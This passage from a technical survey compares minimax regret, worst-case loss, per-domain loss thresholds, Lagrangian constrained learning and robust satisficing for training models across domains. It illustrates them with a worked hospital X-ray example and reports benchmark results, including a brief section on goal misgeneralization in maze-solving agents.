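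| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Worst-case training selects the prediction 0.6 over 0.3, which lowers the loss on the noisy distribution from 0.29 to 0.26 but raises the loss on the other from 0.04 to 0.25. The regret columns show each prediction's regret, also called excess risk, which is its loss minus the lowest loss that either prediction reaches on that distribution. Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the largest regret. This criterion selects 0.3, which has a maximum regret of 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6.

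Minimax regret has its own weakness, which Agarwal and Zhang show with a second example. Three models have losses of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.51, 0.4) on two domains, with the small gap between the last two models on the first domain set here at 0.01. The lowest losses on the two domains are 0 and 0.4, so the models' maximum regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51. Minimax regret therefore selects the second model, although its loss is only 0.01 lower than the third model's on the first domain and 0.5 higher on the second. Worst-case training selects the third model, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

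The first model causes the trouble because its perfect score on the first domain sets a standard that neither of the others can approach, even though it is useless on the second. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this can happen in practice when the best models for different domains are very different, possibly because of overfitting. Regret is the better measure when the lowest losses differ between domains because of noise, but it can mislead when they differ because of specialised models that perform badly on every other domain.

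### A threshold for each domain

A limit on regret is also a threshold on loss, with a different value for each domain. Let $R_d^*$ be the lowest risk that any model in the class reaches on domain *d*. If the developer allows a regret of at most ε everywhere, the condition is

$$R_d(h) - R_d^* \le \varepsilon \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad R_d(h) \le R_d^* + \varepsilon$$

Each domain's risk threshold is its own best attainable risk plus an allowance shared by all domains. The smallest allowance that some model can meet on every domain is the minimax regret, just as the lowest attainable common threshold τ\* is the minimax risk. The developer can choose a larger allowance and optimize a second objective among the models that meet it.

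Agarwal and Zhang formulate a problem of this form, minimising the loss on the pooled training data subject to a regret of at most ε on each training domain. They present it as one interpretation of invariant risk minimisation, which seeks a predictor that works equally well across domains. Their own method instead minimises the largest regret.

For the X-ray company, suppose the labels at C are so inconsistent that even a model built only for C would err on 25% of images, while specialised models at A and B could be perfect. The company's three models then have these regrets:

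| Model | A | B | C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| M2 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| M3 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Minimax regret selects M3. M2, which worst-case training selects, has the highest regret because it makes many avoidable errors at A and B in exchange for coming within 0.02 of the best possible result at C. With an allowance of 0.12, the thresholds are 0.12 at A and B and 0.37 at C, and only M3 meets them. Once the allowance reaches 0.15, M1 also meets the resulting thresholds, and a company that minimises the average as its second objective would switch to M1.

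A patient at C might reasonably object to M1, which misreads 40% of X-rays there. Those errors affect patients whether or not a better model could have avoided them. Subtracting the best attainable risk makes sense for deciding where more training would help, but it is harder to defend as a definition of acceptable care. Some of the noise might also be removed if A and C agreed on how to label borderline images, which would lower a loss that no change of model can reduce.

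The company can impose both kinds of limit. If it requires an error rate of at most 0.35 at every hospital and a regret of at most 0.15, M1 fails the first condition, M2 fails the second and M3 passes both. If no model can meet the error limit at a particular hospital, perhaps the company shouldn't sell the system there.

### Estimating the best attainable risk

The developer doesn't know $R_d^*$ and has to estimate it. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-stage method for convex losses. The developer first trains a separate model for each domain, then estimates $R_d^*$ by measuring that model's loss on fresh data from the domain. Finally, the developer trains the shared model with a form of Group DRO, using the differences between its loss on each domain and that domain's estimate.

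This method gives no usable model until the last stage, and the developer must fix the amount of training in advance. Zhang and colleagues therefore also propose training the specialised models and the shared model together. In each round, the algorithm draws an example from every domain and compares the shared model's loss on it with the loss of that domain's current specialised model. The comparison is biased at first because the specialised models are poor, but the bias shrinks as they improve. Zhang and colleagues prove that the shared model still approaches the optimum at nearly the best possible rate.

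If every estimate is within δ of the truth, every model's calculated regret is also within δ of its true regret, so the selected model's largest regret is at most 2δ above the lowest possible. An estimate is too high when the specialised model is trained on too little data, and this loosens the threshold for that domain. This is most likely in small domains, so a small hospital could get a lenient limit just because it supplied few images. If the developer measures the specialised models on their own training data, overfitting pushes the estimates towards zero, and minimising regret becomes worst-case training again.

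In the X-ray example, the estimate for C can be quite inaccurate without changing the result. If the estimates for A and B are correct, minimax regret selects M3 for any estimate between 0.03 and 0.28 at C. It selects M2 below that range and M1 above it. The company could also tell that an estimate of 0.29 at C is too high, since M2 already reaches 0.27 there.

### Results with worst-case loss and with regret

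Freni and colleagues build worst-case training into random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides the inputs into regions and predicts one number per region. In their main version, they grow the trees as usual and then recalculate these numbers to minimise the highest loss over the training domains. Because the regions stay fixed, this is a convex problem, so standard software can find the optimum. To minimise the highest regret instead, they only have to raise the limit on each domain's loss by that domain's estimated best loss. The guarantee for mixtures also holds for regret, because the best loss on a mixture is never lower than the average of the domains' best losses, weighted by their shares of the mixture.

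A simple simulation with three training domains measured how closely different methods approached the ideal worst-case predictor. Over 100 runs, the mean integrated squared error was 2.25 for the modified forest, 6.97 for an ordinary forest and 11.88 for a neural network trained with Group DRO, even though the network had the same objective as the modified forest. So at least in this example, the type of model and the quality of the optimisation mattered more than the choice between average and worst-case loss. All the worst-case methods here used squared error, so the simulation doesn't test whether regret is better.

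*Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) gives a theoretical comparison of minimising the worst regret and minimising the worst loss in linear regression. It considers a single source distribution and any target distribution within a given distance of it, and judges each method by its regret on the target. Minimising the worst regret achieves the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. Minimising the worst loss can fall short by a factor that grows with the number of inputs and outputs, although it achieves the best rate when there are only a few outputs. Ordinary regression with a suitable penalty on large coefficients does as well as minimising regret, so a developer can sometimes get the benefit without calculating regret.

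### Reference losses for language-model data

The domains in a language model's training data, such as web pages, computer code and e-mails, differ greatly in how predictable they are. Code, for example, is easier to predict than most prose. If a developer minimised the worst raw loss, training would focus mostly on the least predictable kind of text.

DoReMi (Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses a form of excess loss to avoid this. The developer trains a reference model, then uses Group DRO to train a small proxy model. DoReMi gives more weight to domains where the proxy's loss is furthest above the reference model's (Chen, Miao and colleagues, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, 2026). The developer averages these domain weights over the proxy's whole training run and uses the averages as the data proportions for training the large model.

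The reference loss replaces $R_d^*$, but the two can differ considerably. A reference model trained on everything may not be the best possible model for any domain. If it does poorly on a domain, its loss there is high, and the domain appears to need less attention than it does. The large model then trains on fixed proportions, with no limit on its loss in any domain. Sagawa and colleagues showed that fixed weights may not reproduce a worst-case solution when the loss is non-convex.

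By 2026 DoReMi had become a common baseline rather than the leading method. Chen and colleagues criticise it because developers have to repeat the whole procedure when they change the model's architecture, the training configuration or the set of domains. In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), Yuan, Lei and colleagues found that DoReMi's weights oscillated strongly during training. They used several methods to choose proportions for 17 domains and trained a one-billion-parameter model on each mixture. Average accuracy over 13 tests was 45.75% with proportions set by hand, 47.94% with DoReMi, 48.22% with RegMix and 48.50% with their own method. DoReMi needed about 87 times as much computation as their method to find its proportions.

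When the target data was restricted to computer code and e-mails, DoReMi scored 38.18%, far ahead of RegMix at 33.15% and just behind the study's own method at 38.35%. Differences of a few tenths of a point between single mixtures don't establish much, particularly when the developers of one method run the comparison. Average accuracy on general tests is also a poor measure of whether DoReMi achieved its stated aim of avoiding bad results in any one domain.

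### Regret and the wrong goal

Regret has also proved useful in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to the corner does almost as well in training as one that has learned to find the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse that learned to go to the corner still navigates competently, but to the wrong place, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

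Each maze corresponds to a domain, and the agent's regret in a maze is the best possible expected return minus the agent's expected return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training for the highest average return can allow the failure. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the mazes, and training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible average. An agent that always goes to the corner can then meet the stopping criterion.

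They also prove that this can't happen under minimax regret. If training gets within ε of the lowest possible maximum regret, the agent's return is within ε of the best possible return on any selection of the available mazes. Because the agent sees the whole maze, a perfect agent would have no regret in any of them. The lowest possible maximum regret is therefore zero, and the trained agent's regret is at most ε in every maze. The proof relies only on this condition, which is a domain-specific threshold with allowance ε. If the agent sees only part of the maze, the guarantee is somewhat weaker.

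Maximising the lowest return wouldn't be enough. Some mazes may offer little reward to any agent, and such a maze can determine the lowest return no matter how the agent behaves in the others, much as a noisy hospital determines the worst loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that goal misgeneralization can also occur under this objective.

The experiments compared training on randomly drawn grid-world mazes with methods in which a second program looks for mazes where the agent has high regret. The regret-based methods were more robust to the failure, but they did not always find a minimax-regret policy. Some of their agents still pursued the wrong goal, though less often with the more advanced methods. The approach also requires the designer to be able to generate mazes with the cheese away from the corner and to reward the agent correctly in them. If the cheese is in the corner of every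 available maze, a mouse that goes to the corner has no regret in any of them.

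## Thresholds written as constraints, 2020 to 2025

The X-ray company could check its three finished models against a limit by looking at their losses. A neural network has far too many possible settings for that, so the company needs a training procedure that takes the limit into account along the way. With a common threshold, and the average as the second objective, the problem is

$$\min_h \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{d=1}^{M} R_d(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_d(h) \le \tau \text{ for every } d = 1, \dots, M$$

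Gradient descent can reduce a loss, but it has no built-in way to enforce a limit. The usual solution is to penalize each violation and adjust the penalty weights during training.

### The Lagrangian and its multipliers

The price for domain *d* is its multiplier, $\lambda_d \ge 0$. Adding the priced violations to the average loss gives the Lagrangian:

$$L(h, \lambda) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_d R_d(h) + \sum_d \lambda_d\,(R_d(h) - \tau)$$

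Suppose a regulator sees the company's model and then sets the multipliers to make *L* as large as possible. If the model exceeds the limit at hospital C, she can make *L* as large as she likes by raising $\lambda_C$. If the model meets every limit, no multiplier can increase *L*, so her best choice is to set them all to zero, which leaves the average loss. A company that minimises *L* against this regulator is therefore solving the constrained problem.

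Collecting the terms for each domain shows what the multipliers do to training:

$$L(h, \lambda) = \sum_d \left(\frac{1}{M} + \lambda_d\right) R_d(h) \;-\; \tau \sum_d \lambda_d$$

The last sum doesn't depend on the model. For fixed multipliers, minimising the Lagrangian is just average-risk training with extra weight $\lambda_d$ on domain *d*. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step on the model's parameters θ and an update of every multiplier:

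$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \sum_d \left(\frac{1}{M} + \lambda_d\right) R_d(\theta), \qquad \lambda_d \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_d + \eta\,(R_d(\theta) - \tau)\big)$$

Here α and η are step sizes. Each multiplier rises in proportion to the violation, falls in proportion to the slack, and never goes below zero.

Suppose the company starts with M1's losses, a limit of 0.30, η = 1 and all multipliers at zero. The table shows the first update next to that of Group DRO, which starts with a weight of one third on each hospital. It then shows a second update, after training has brought the losses to 0.21, 0.22 and 0.28.

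| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in round 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Multiplier after round 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Group DRO weight after round 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Loss in round 2 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Multiplier after round 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Group DRO weight after round 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

Both algorithms shift weight to C after the first round. In the second round C is within its limit, so the constrained algorithm lowers C's multiplier, and four more rounds like this would bring the multiplier to zero. But Group DRO raises C's weight again because C is still the worst of the three. Under the constrained algorithm, a hospital safely within its limit ends up affecting training only through its ordinary share of the average.

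### Two ways the multipliers fail to settle

Suppose that in each round the company picks whichever of the three finished models has the lowest Lagrangian, instead of taking a gradient step. With τ at 0.30, that model is M1 until C's multiplier passes 0.23. M1 exceeds the limit at C by 0.10, so the multiplier reaches 0.30 after three rounds, and M3 then has the lowest Lagrangian. M3's loss at C is exactly 0.30, so the multiplier stops changing and the company has found the right model.

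With a limit of 0.29, the procedure never settles on one model. Only M2 meets the limit, with an average loss of 0.27. M3 misses it by 0.01, so C's multiplier rises slowly and takes nearly 300 rounds to pass 3.22, where M2 becomes the better choice. But M2 is 0.02 under the limit, so the multiplier falls again and the procedure switches back to M3. It keeps alternating this way, choosing M3 twice as often as M2. If the company stops at an arbitrary moment, it will probably have a model that breaks the limit.

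Averaged over a cycle, the loss at C is exactly 0.29 and the average loss is 0.206. A company would get these figures by choosing between M2 and M3 at random for each X-ray, in those proportions. None of the three models can match them alone. The duality gap is the difference between 0.27, the best average loss for a single feasible model, and 0.206, the highest value the multipliers can reach.

At τ = 0.25, no model is feasible, and C's multiplier rises by at least 0.02 in every round. In practice, a multiplier that keeps growing is a sign that the limit may be impossible to meet.

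### Relaxed minimax fairness

Diana and colleagues analysed this procedure in *Minimax Group Fairness*, where the domains are groups of people. They describe it as a game between a learner that finds the best model for the current weights and a regulator that updates the multipliers. The procedure outputs a random choice among the models from all rounds, which deals with the cycling described above. They prove that, after enough rounds, this mixture's average loss is within ε of the best possible and its loss on each group exceeds that group's limit by at most ε.

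The second half of the proof relies on losses lying between 0 and 1. If a group exceeded its limit by more than ε, the regulator could set that group's multiplier to 1/ε, making the penalty more than 1. The learner would then do better with any feasible model, however high its average loss.

The same paper gives a worst-case algorithm with exponential weights, much like Group DRO's. For three groups and ε = 0.05, its proof requires 220 rounds, compared with about 16 million for the threshold version. The larger figure is only an upper bound, and the X-ray example settled into its cycle within 300 rounds. Still, the theory gives a much weaker guarantee of how quickly the multipliers converge.

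Limits of the form "at most τ" have a practical advantage over equal error rates because their multipliers are never negative. Every example therefore keeps a non-negative weight, and a convex problem such as linear regression stays convex. Forcing losses to be equal can require negative weights, which make the problem non-convex. Diana and colleagues could run the equal-error method on linear regression only where the weights happened to stay positive. One such case was hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups. There, the equal-error model had higher errors than the worst-case model in winter and autumn, and did not have lower errors in any season.

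The six datasets ranged from 395 Portuguese school students to 50,790 internet connections, and the groups included races, sexes, occupations and network protocols. The researchers drew each trade-off curve by running the threshold algorithm at a series of limits. On 45,211 records from a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing, grouped by the customer's job, they trained with logarithmic loss and got a smooth, bowed curve between overall loss and worst-group loss. The curve for error rates had a similar shape, which matters because the guarantee assumes that the learner can find the exact minimiser, and that is feasible here for log loss but not for the error rate.

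These curves come from the training data. Two separate tests of the worst-case algorithm held back a quarter of the examples. On the bicycle data, training and held-back errors were nearly identical in every season, and on the internet connection data, the highest group error was 0.0022 in training and 0.0029 on held-back examples. The held-back examples came from the same groups as the training examples, so neither test measures performance at a new hospital.

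### Learning under a limit from a finite sample

Training a neural network doesn't give the learner an exact minimiser, and the company knows its hospitals only through samples. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) studies what a learner can guarantee under these conditions. It adapts the classical definition of "probably approximately correct" learning, which requires an algorithm to come close to the lowest possible loss with high probability. That requirement isn't enough when there are constraints, because a model with an excellent average loss may still violate them.

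A class of models is "nearly" learnable under constraints if some algorithm, given enough examples from each distribution, finds a model *h* that satisfies two conditions with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$|R_0(h) - P^*| \le \varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_d(h) \le \tau + \varepsilon \text{ for every } d$$

For the X-ray company, $R_0$ is the average risk over the hospitals and $P^*$ is the lowest average risk of any feasible model. The developer can make ε and δ as small as she likes by collecting more data. The extra tolerance $\varepsilon_0$ is fixed and depends on how flexible the models are. It appears only in the first condition, so with enough data the learner has to come arbitrarily close to meeting the limits, even if its average risk stays somewhat above $P^*$.

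Imposing the limits on the training sample and solving that problem exactly can fail even with unlimited data. M3's true error rate at C is exactly 0.30, so its measured rate will exceed 0.30 in about half of all large samples, and the company would then reject M3 and use M2 instead. Chamon and colleagues construct a worse case with two models and two constraints. The better model exactly meets both limits, and any sampling error that helps with one constraint hurts with the other. The better model therefore violates a constraint in practically every sample, and the learner chooses the other model, whose loss is 1/8 instead of 1/16.

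Loosening the limits slightly would readmit the better model, but it would also admit models that break the true limits. The researchers point out that developers can rarely estimate how much to loosen them, and recommend working with the Lagrangian on the sample instead.

### Why non-convex losses need not leave a gap

A duality gap like the one at τ = 0.29 can be an obstacle to this, since the highest value the multipliers can reach may lie well below the best average of any single feasible model. The gap arises because the company can't mix M2 and M3 without randomness. A sufficiently flexible model could do so by using M2's predictions on one third of the images and M3's on the rest, dividing the images by some fine detail so that every hospital's error rate is the same weighted average of the two models' rates. This single model would have a loss of 0.29 at C and an average of 0.206,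 which would close the gap.

The conditions of the theorem make this kind of division possible. For classification with non-convex losses, Chamon and colleagues assume that

- there are finitely many labels, and no single input has positive probability given its label;
- any function assembled from pieces of two allowed functions is itself allowed, in the idealised class that contains all mixtures of the models;
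- every function in that idealised class has a real model within an average distance ν of it;
- the loss changes by at most *K* times the change in the prediction;
- training losses approach true losses uniformly as the sample grows;
- some model beats every limit with room to spare.

Neither condition is needed if the losses are convex. The theorem is still useful in that case, because a convex loss doesn't make training a neural network a convex problem.

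Let $\hat{D}^*$ be the highest value that the multipliers can reach on the sample. Then with high probability

$$|P^* - \hat{D}^*| \le (1 + \Delta)(K\nu + \bar{\zeta})$$

and at least one model that minimises the Lagrangian at the best multipliers satisfies $R_d(h) \le \tau + \zeta_d$ on every domain. Here $\zeta_d$ is the sampling error on domain *d* and $\bar{\zeta}$ is the largest of these errors. Δ bounds the sum of the multipliers, so the estimate gets worse as the limits become harder to meet.

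If the maximum loss is *B* and some model beats every limit by a margin ξ (after an allowance for ν), Δ is at most *B*/ξ. In the X-ray example with τ at 0.30, M2 has a margin of 0.03, so the bound on Δ is about 33, although a multiplier of 0.3 was enough. At τ\*, the lowest threshold that any model can meet, the margin is zero and the theorem doesn't apply, so it covers a satisficing developer only if they set the threshold slightly higher.

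The sampling errors can also be large. One version of the bound uses the VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns a class of models can fit. For a very simple class with a VC dimension of 10 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives an error of about 0.10 for a hospital with 10,000 images and about 0.42 for one with 400. A limit of 0.30 would become a guarantee of 0.40 at the first hospital and 0.72 at the second. Neural networks have much higher VC dimensions, so the theorem is more useful as evidence that the approach is sound than as a source of usable numbers. It also covers only the distributions that supplied the samples.

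### Getting a single model out of the procedure

The theorem guarantees that *one* of the minimising models meets the limits, but the algorithm may return another. At τ = 0.29 and a multiplier of 3.22, M2 and M3 have almost the same Lagrangian, but only M2 is feasible. For this reason, Chamon and colleagues guarantee that their algorithm's final round gives a good estimate of $P^*$, but not that its final model is feasible. To guarantee both a near-optimal average and approximate feasibility, they too have to pick a model at random from all the rounds.

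Few developers want to store hundreds of neural networks and choose one for each patient. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) notes that the last or best model often works well in practice, and tries to explain this by comparing the network with an unrestricted function that solves the same problem. The two should be closer when the network is richer. *AL-CoLe* (2025) instead changes the objective to an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a further penalty on violations to the usual multiplier terms. With a heavy enough penalty on squared violations, the penalty for M3's excess of 0.01 would outweigh its better average, so the company would choose M2. The paper proves that, as the multipliers approach their best values, the models approach a feasible optimum without averaging or randomisation.

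Training the network almost to completion before every multiplier update also takes a lot of computation, so developers usually take one gradient step, or one pass through the data, between updates. Chamon and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence guarantees no longer hold then. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025), which requires quantities to equal a target instead of staying below it, reports that single gradient steps still produced feasible models with low losses.

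An experiment by Chamon and colleagues shows how much a multiplier can change during training. An image classifier trained in the ordinary way correctly classified 85.4% of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but fewer than 15% after an attack changed each pixel by up to 1% of its range. The researchers then minimised the loss on clean images subject to a limit on the loss on attacked images. The multiplier on that limit climbed above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. The resulting classifier was much more robust than the ordinary one, and more accurate on clean images than a classifier trained only on attacked images.

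A fixed penalty weight couldn't have followed that path. But the method took two to five times as many passes through the data as training on attacked images alone, and the researchers set the limits by trial and error. The experiment had one constraint, on artificially altered images, so it tests the multiplier method but not limits on several real domains.

### Limiting the change in predictions

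*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) applies multipliers to new domains directly, but it limits how much a model's prediction can change between domains rather than limiting the loss. The paper assumes that domains differ only in how they alter an underlying image. For instance, two hospitals might stain the same tissue differently without changing whether it contains a tumour. *G*(*x*, *e*) is the image *x* as it would look in domain *e*. If a model's prediction never changes under *G*, its risk is the same in every domain. Minimising its average risk then also minimises its worst-case risk, even over domains that the developer has never seen.

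Exact invariance is too strict for a neural network, so they allow a small average change:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\,\mathrm{dist}\big(f(x),\, f(G(x, e))\big)\,\big] \le \gamma \text{ for every domain } e$$

A model that gives every image the same label meets this constraint perfectly and may be wrong half the time. Only the objective lowers the loss, and the method doesn't guarantee a maximum loss on any domain. The developer doesn't know *G*, so the researchers train a second network to redraw images from one training domain in the style of others. Their theory has one multiplier per domain, but the version they tested uses a single multiplier for all domains and takes one gradient step per update.

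The table shows average percentage accuracy on unseen domains. ColoredMNIST contains handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label better than their shape does, but the relation between colour and label is reversed in one of its three domains. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and FMoW contains aerial images of land use.

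| Training | ColoredMNIST | PACS | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-risk | 36.7 | 83.0 | 73.3 | 51.3 |
| Group DRO | 36.8 | 83.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Model-based | 68.5 | 85.6 | 94.8 | 52.3 |

On ColoredMNIST, where 75% is the best possible score, the redrawing network turned red digits green, and the constraint forced the classifier to ignore colour. When the domain with reversed colours was unseen in training, average-risk training and Group DRO both scored about 10%, while the model-based method scored 63.5%. The large gain on Camelyon17 has a similar explanation, since much of the difference between the hospitals is in colour and brightness.

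The adjustable multiplier accounts for part of the gain. With a fixed penalty weight, accuracy on ColoredMNIST was 58.1%, and one run never met the limit on prediction changes. Adding the redrawn images to ordinary training data gave 48.3%. Both accuracies are well above that of average-risk training, so much of the gain probably comes from the redrawing network.

The PACS results are less convincing. The model-based method gained about 10 points on sketches but scored 80.6% on art, below both average-risk training (83.2%) and Group DRO (84.4%). Its lead also depends on the baseline, since Sener and Koltun later reported 85.5% for average-risk training on PACS, practically the same as the model-based result. The two studies may have chosen their settings differently, and such choices can evidently matter as much as the method.

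### Keeping the average loss optimal

Sener and Koltun's method lowers a penalty while keeping the average loss optimal. They avoid the Lagrangian because they consider optimising its multiplier intractable for large networks, although the two studies from 2021 had done this with medium-sized ones. Instead, they keep each update within an expected distance of $D/\sqrt{t}$ from the gradient of the average loss at step *t*. They prove that training still converges to a point where the average loss is locally flat, which is the most that ordinary gradient descent guarantees for a non-convex loss.

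Searching over all permitted updates would be impossible, so for each parameter the algorithm considers only the ordinary gradient and its reverse. It assigns each a probability based on the penalty and the distance. As training proceeds, the distance counts for more and the ordinary gradient becomes more likely.

They tested the method on seven problems from WILDS, mostly with CORAL as the penalty. The measures differ from row to row, but higher is better for all of them.

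| Problem | Average-risk | CORAL | CORAL with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (animal photographs) | 31.0 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue) | 70.3 | 59.5 | 75.2 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | 27.2 | 17.9 | 25.8 |
| FMoW (land use, worst region) | 32.8 | 31.0 | 33.9 |
| Amazon (reviews, 10th percentile) | 53.8 | 52.9 | 53.7 |
| Py150 (computer code) | 67.9 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| PovertyMap (satellite images) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

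The constraint improved CORAL on all seven datasets. The paper reports six wins over average-risk training, but its figures support only five, because the Amazon result is 0.1 lower. On Camelyon17 and PovertyMap, the gain over average-risk training is smaller than that method's standard deviation between runs.

The constraint also did not fully protect performance on the training domains. On new FMoW examples from those domains, the constrained method scored 56.0, while average-risk training scored 58.3. One possible reason is that the method is slow. It needs a separate gradient for every domain in a batch, and a pass through Camelyon17 took 72 minutes instead of 19. Every method had the same total time, so the constrained method made fewer passes.

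On DomainBed, the constraint raised average accuracy over seven datasets from 67.5% to 68.2% for CORAL and from 65.6% to 67.7% for VREx, another penalty method. Average-risk training scored 66.6%. On ColoredMNIST, CORAL gained only one point, from 51.5% to 52.5%. This is probably because, as Sener and Koltun note, their formulation makes no sense when good performance on the training domains depends on a misleading feature. A model that ignores colour has a higher average training loss than one that uses it, so requiring the lowest average loss excludes the model that would work on the new domain.

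### No direct test on unseen domains

Other methods that use multipliers with several data sources also limit something other than the loss. *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization* (2021) constrains how well a network separates the content of an image from features specific to its domain. In *Cross-Learning from Scarce Data via Multi-Task Constrained Optimization*, Agorio, Cerviño and colleagues (2025) train a separate model for each source and limit how far its parameters can differ from a shared set. All the sources share one model if the limit is zero, but a very loose limit gives each source its own model, which is little help to a hospital that supplied no data.

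A limited search found no experiment that sets a loss limit for each training domain and compares the result with Group DRO and average-risk training on unseen domains. One may exist, but it is not in the studies most likely to contain it. Diana and colleagues set such limits but do not test on unseen domains. Robey and colleagues test on unseen domains against both baselines, but their limits apply to predictions rather than to each domain's loss.

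Such an experiment would be simple to run but easy to get wrong. The developer would have to choose τ without looking at the test domain, for example by holding out each training domain in turn. The network would need enough regularisation to keep its training losses away from zero. Detecting a modest difference would take many runs on a dataset like Camelyon17, where Robey and colleagues report an uncertainty of almost 10 points for average-risk training.

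The gain might well be small. Worst-case and average-risk training are the two ends of the useful range of thresholds, and their average accuracies on unseen domains differed by at most half a point on both datasets where Robey and colleagues tested them.

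## A target at home and slow decline away from it: robust satisficing, 2009 to 2026

The multiplier methods put no limit on how far a model's loss can rise at a hospital such as D, which supplied no training data. In robust satisficing, the developer sets a target for the loss on a single reference distribution, then looks for the model that meets this target and whose loss rises most slowly as the data move away from that distribution.

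### From profit targets to fragility

The method grew out of business decisions, where targets are common. Sim and colleagues cite a survey of 74 executive MBA students, over 90% of whom said their companies set profit targets in every accounting period. They also cite Mao, who concluded in 1970 that managers think of risk as the prospect of missing a target rate of return.

The simplest way to score a risky plan against a target is by its probability of reaching it, but this can favour reckless plans. Suppose a manager who wants at least to break even can invest in two independent projects, each with a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 100. If she puts all her money into one project, she succeeds 90% of the time. If she splits it, both projects have to succeed, so the probability falls to 81%, but her risk of losing the full 100 also falls, from 10% to 1%. In 2009 Brown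 and Sim set out axioms for a family of satisficing measures, which score how well an uncertain pay-off meets a target. These measures are built to favour diversification, so they would not favour the single project here.

In practice the manager doesn't know these probabilities. She has last year's records, and next year may be different. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, keep the target and allow for this uncertainty. Written for losses, their problem is

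$$\min_{h,\; k \ge 0} \; k \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_P(h) - \tau \le k \, d(P, \hat{P}) \text{ for every distribution } P$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the reference distribution, usually the training sample, and $d$ measures how far another distribution is from it. At the reference the distance is zero, so the model's loss there must be at most τ. Elsewhere the loss may exceed τ by at most *k* times the distance. The smallest *k* for which a model satisfies this bound is the model's fragility.

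Long and colleagues tested this on investment portfolios and on stock levels in a network of shops. They report that it improved results on new data by several measures. They attribute the improvement to a weaker "optimizer's curse", in which the decision that looks best on limited data tends to turn out worse than it looked.

### How far apart two distributions are

The usual choice for *d* is the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand with one grain for every X-ray, the distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where the work for each grain is its share of the heap times how far it moves. In a simple example, each image is described by one number, its brightness. If the scanner at D makes every image brighter by 0.2 and nothing else differs, D is at a distance of 0.2. If it brightens only half of them by that much, the distance is 0.1.

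For real images, the developer has to choose a more elaborate measure of distance. Pixel values are a poor basis for it, because shifting an X-ray slightly to the left changes thousands of them without changing the diagnosis. The developer also has to decide how far apart two labels are, and the meaningfulness of any guarantee in terms of distance depends on both choices.

The target applies only to the reference distribution, so robust satisficing does not set a limit on the loss in each domain. Suppose the X-ray company uses the pooled data from A, B and C as its reference. M1, with an average error rate of 0.15, meets a target of 0.20 even though its error rate at C is 0.40. The only protection for C comes from the fragility, *k*. If C is at a distance of 0.5 from the pool, M1's fragility is at least (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.5, or 0.4, and another model might have a lower fragility. Once the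 company has a model with a fragility of 0.3, it can calculate that the error rate at C is at most 0.35, but it can't require that limit in advance, as it could by setting a threshold for every hospital.

### A radius or a target

The main alternative to robust satisficing is distance-based distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The developer chooses a radius *r* and minimises the highest loss over all distributions within *r* of the reference. Group DRO belongs to the same family, but it considers mixtures of known groups instead of all distributions within a radius.

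Take two models whose worst log loss at distance *r* from the reference is

$$U: \; 0.10 + 2r \qquad\qquad V: \; 0.18 + 0.5r$$

for distances up to 1. U is better at the reference and V declines more slowly. With a radius below 0.08/1.5, or about 0.053, DRO selects U, and with a larger radius it selects V.

For robust satisficing with a target of 0.20, both models have their highest excess per unit of distance at a distance of 1. U's fragility is 2.10 − 0.20 = 1.9 and V's is 0.68 − 0.20 = 0.48, so V is the better choice by a wide margin. With a target of 0.12, V is inadmissible because its loss at the reference is 0.18. U is the only choice, with a fragility of 1.98.

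A third model, W, complicates this. Its loss is 0.19 at the reference, rises steeply to 0.50 at a distance of 0.1, and stays at 0.50 at greater distances.

| Target | Fragility of U | Fragility of V | Fragility of W | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.98 | not admissible | not admissible | U |
| 0.20 | 1.90 | 0.48 | 3.00 | V |
| 0.49 | 1.61 | 0.19 | 0.10 | W |

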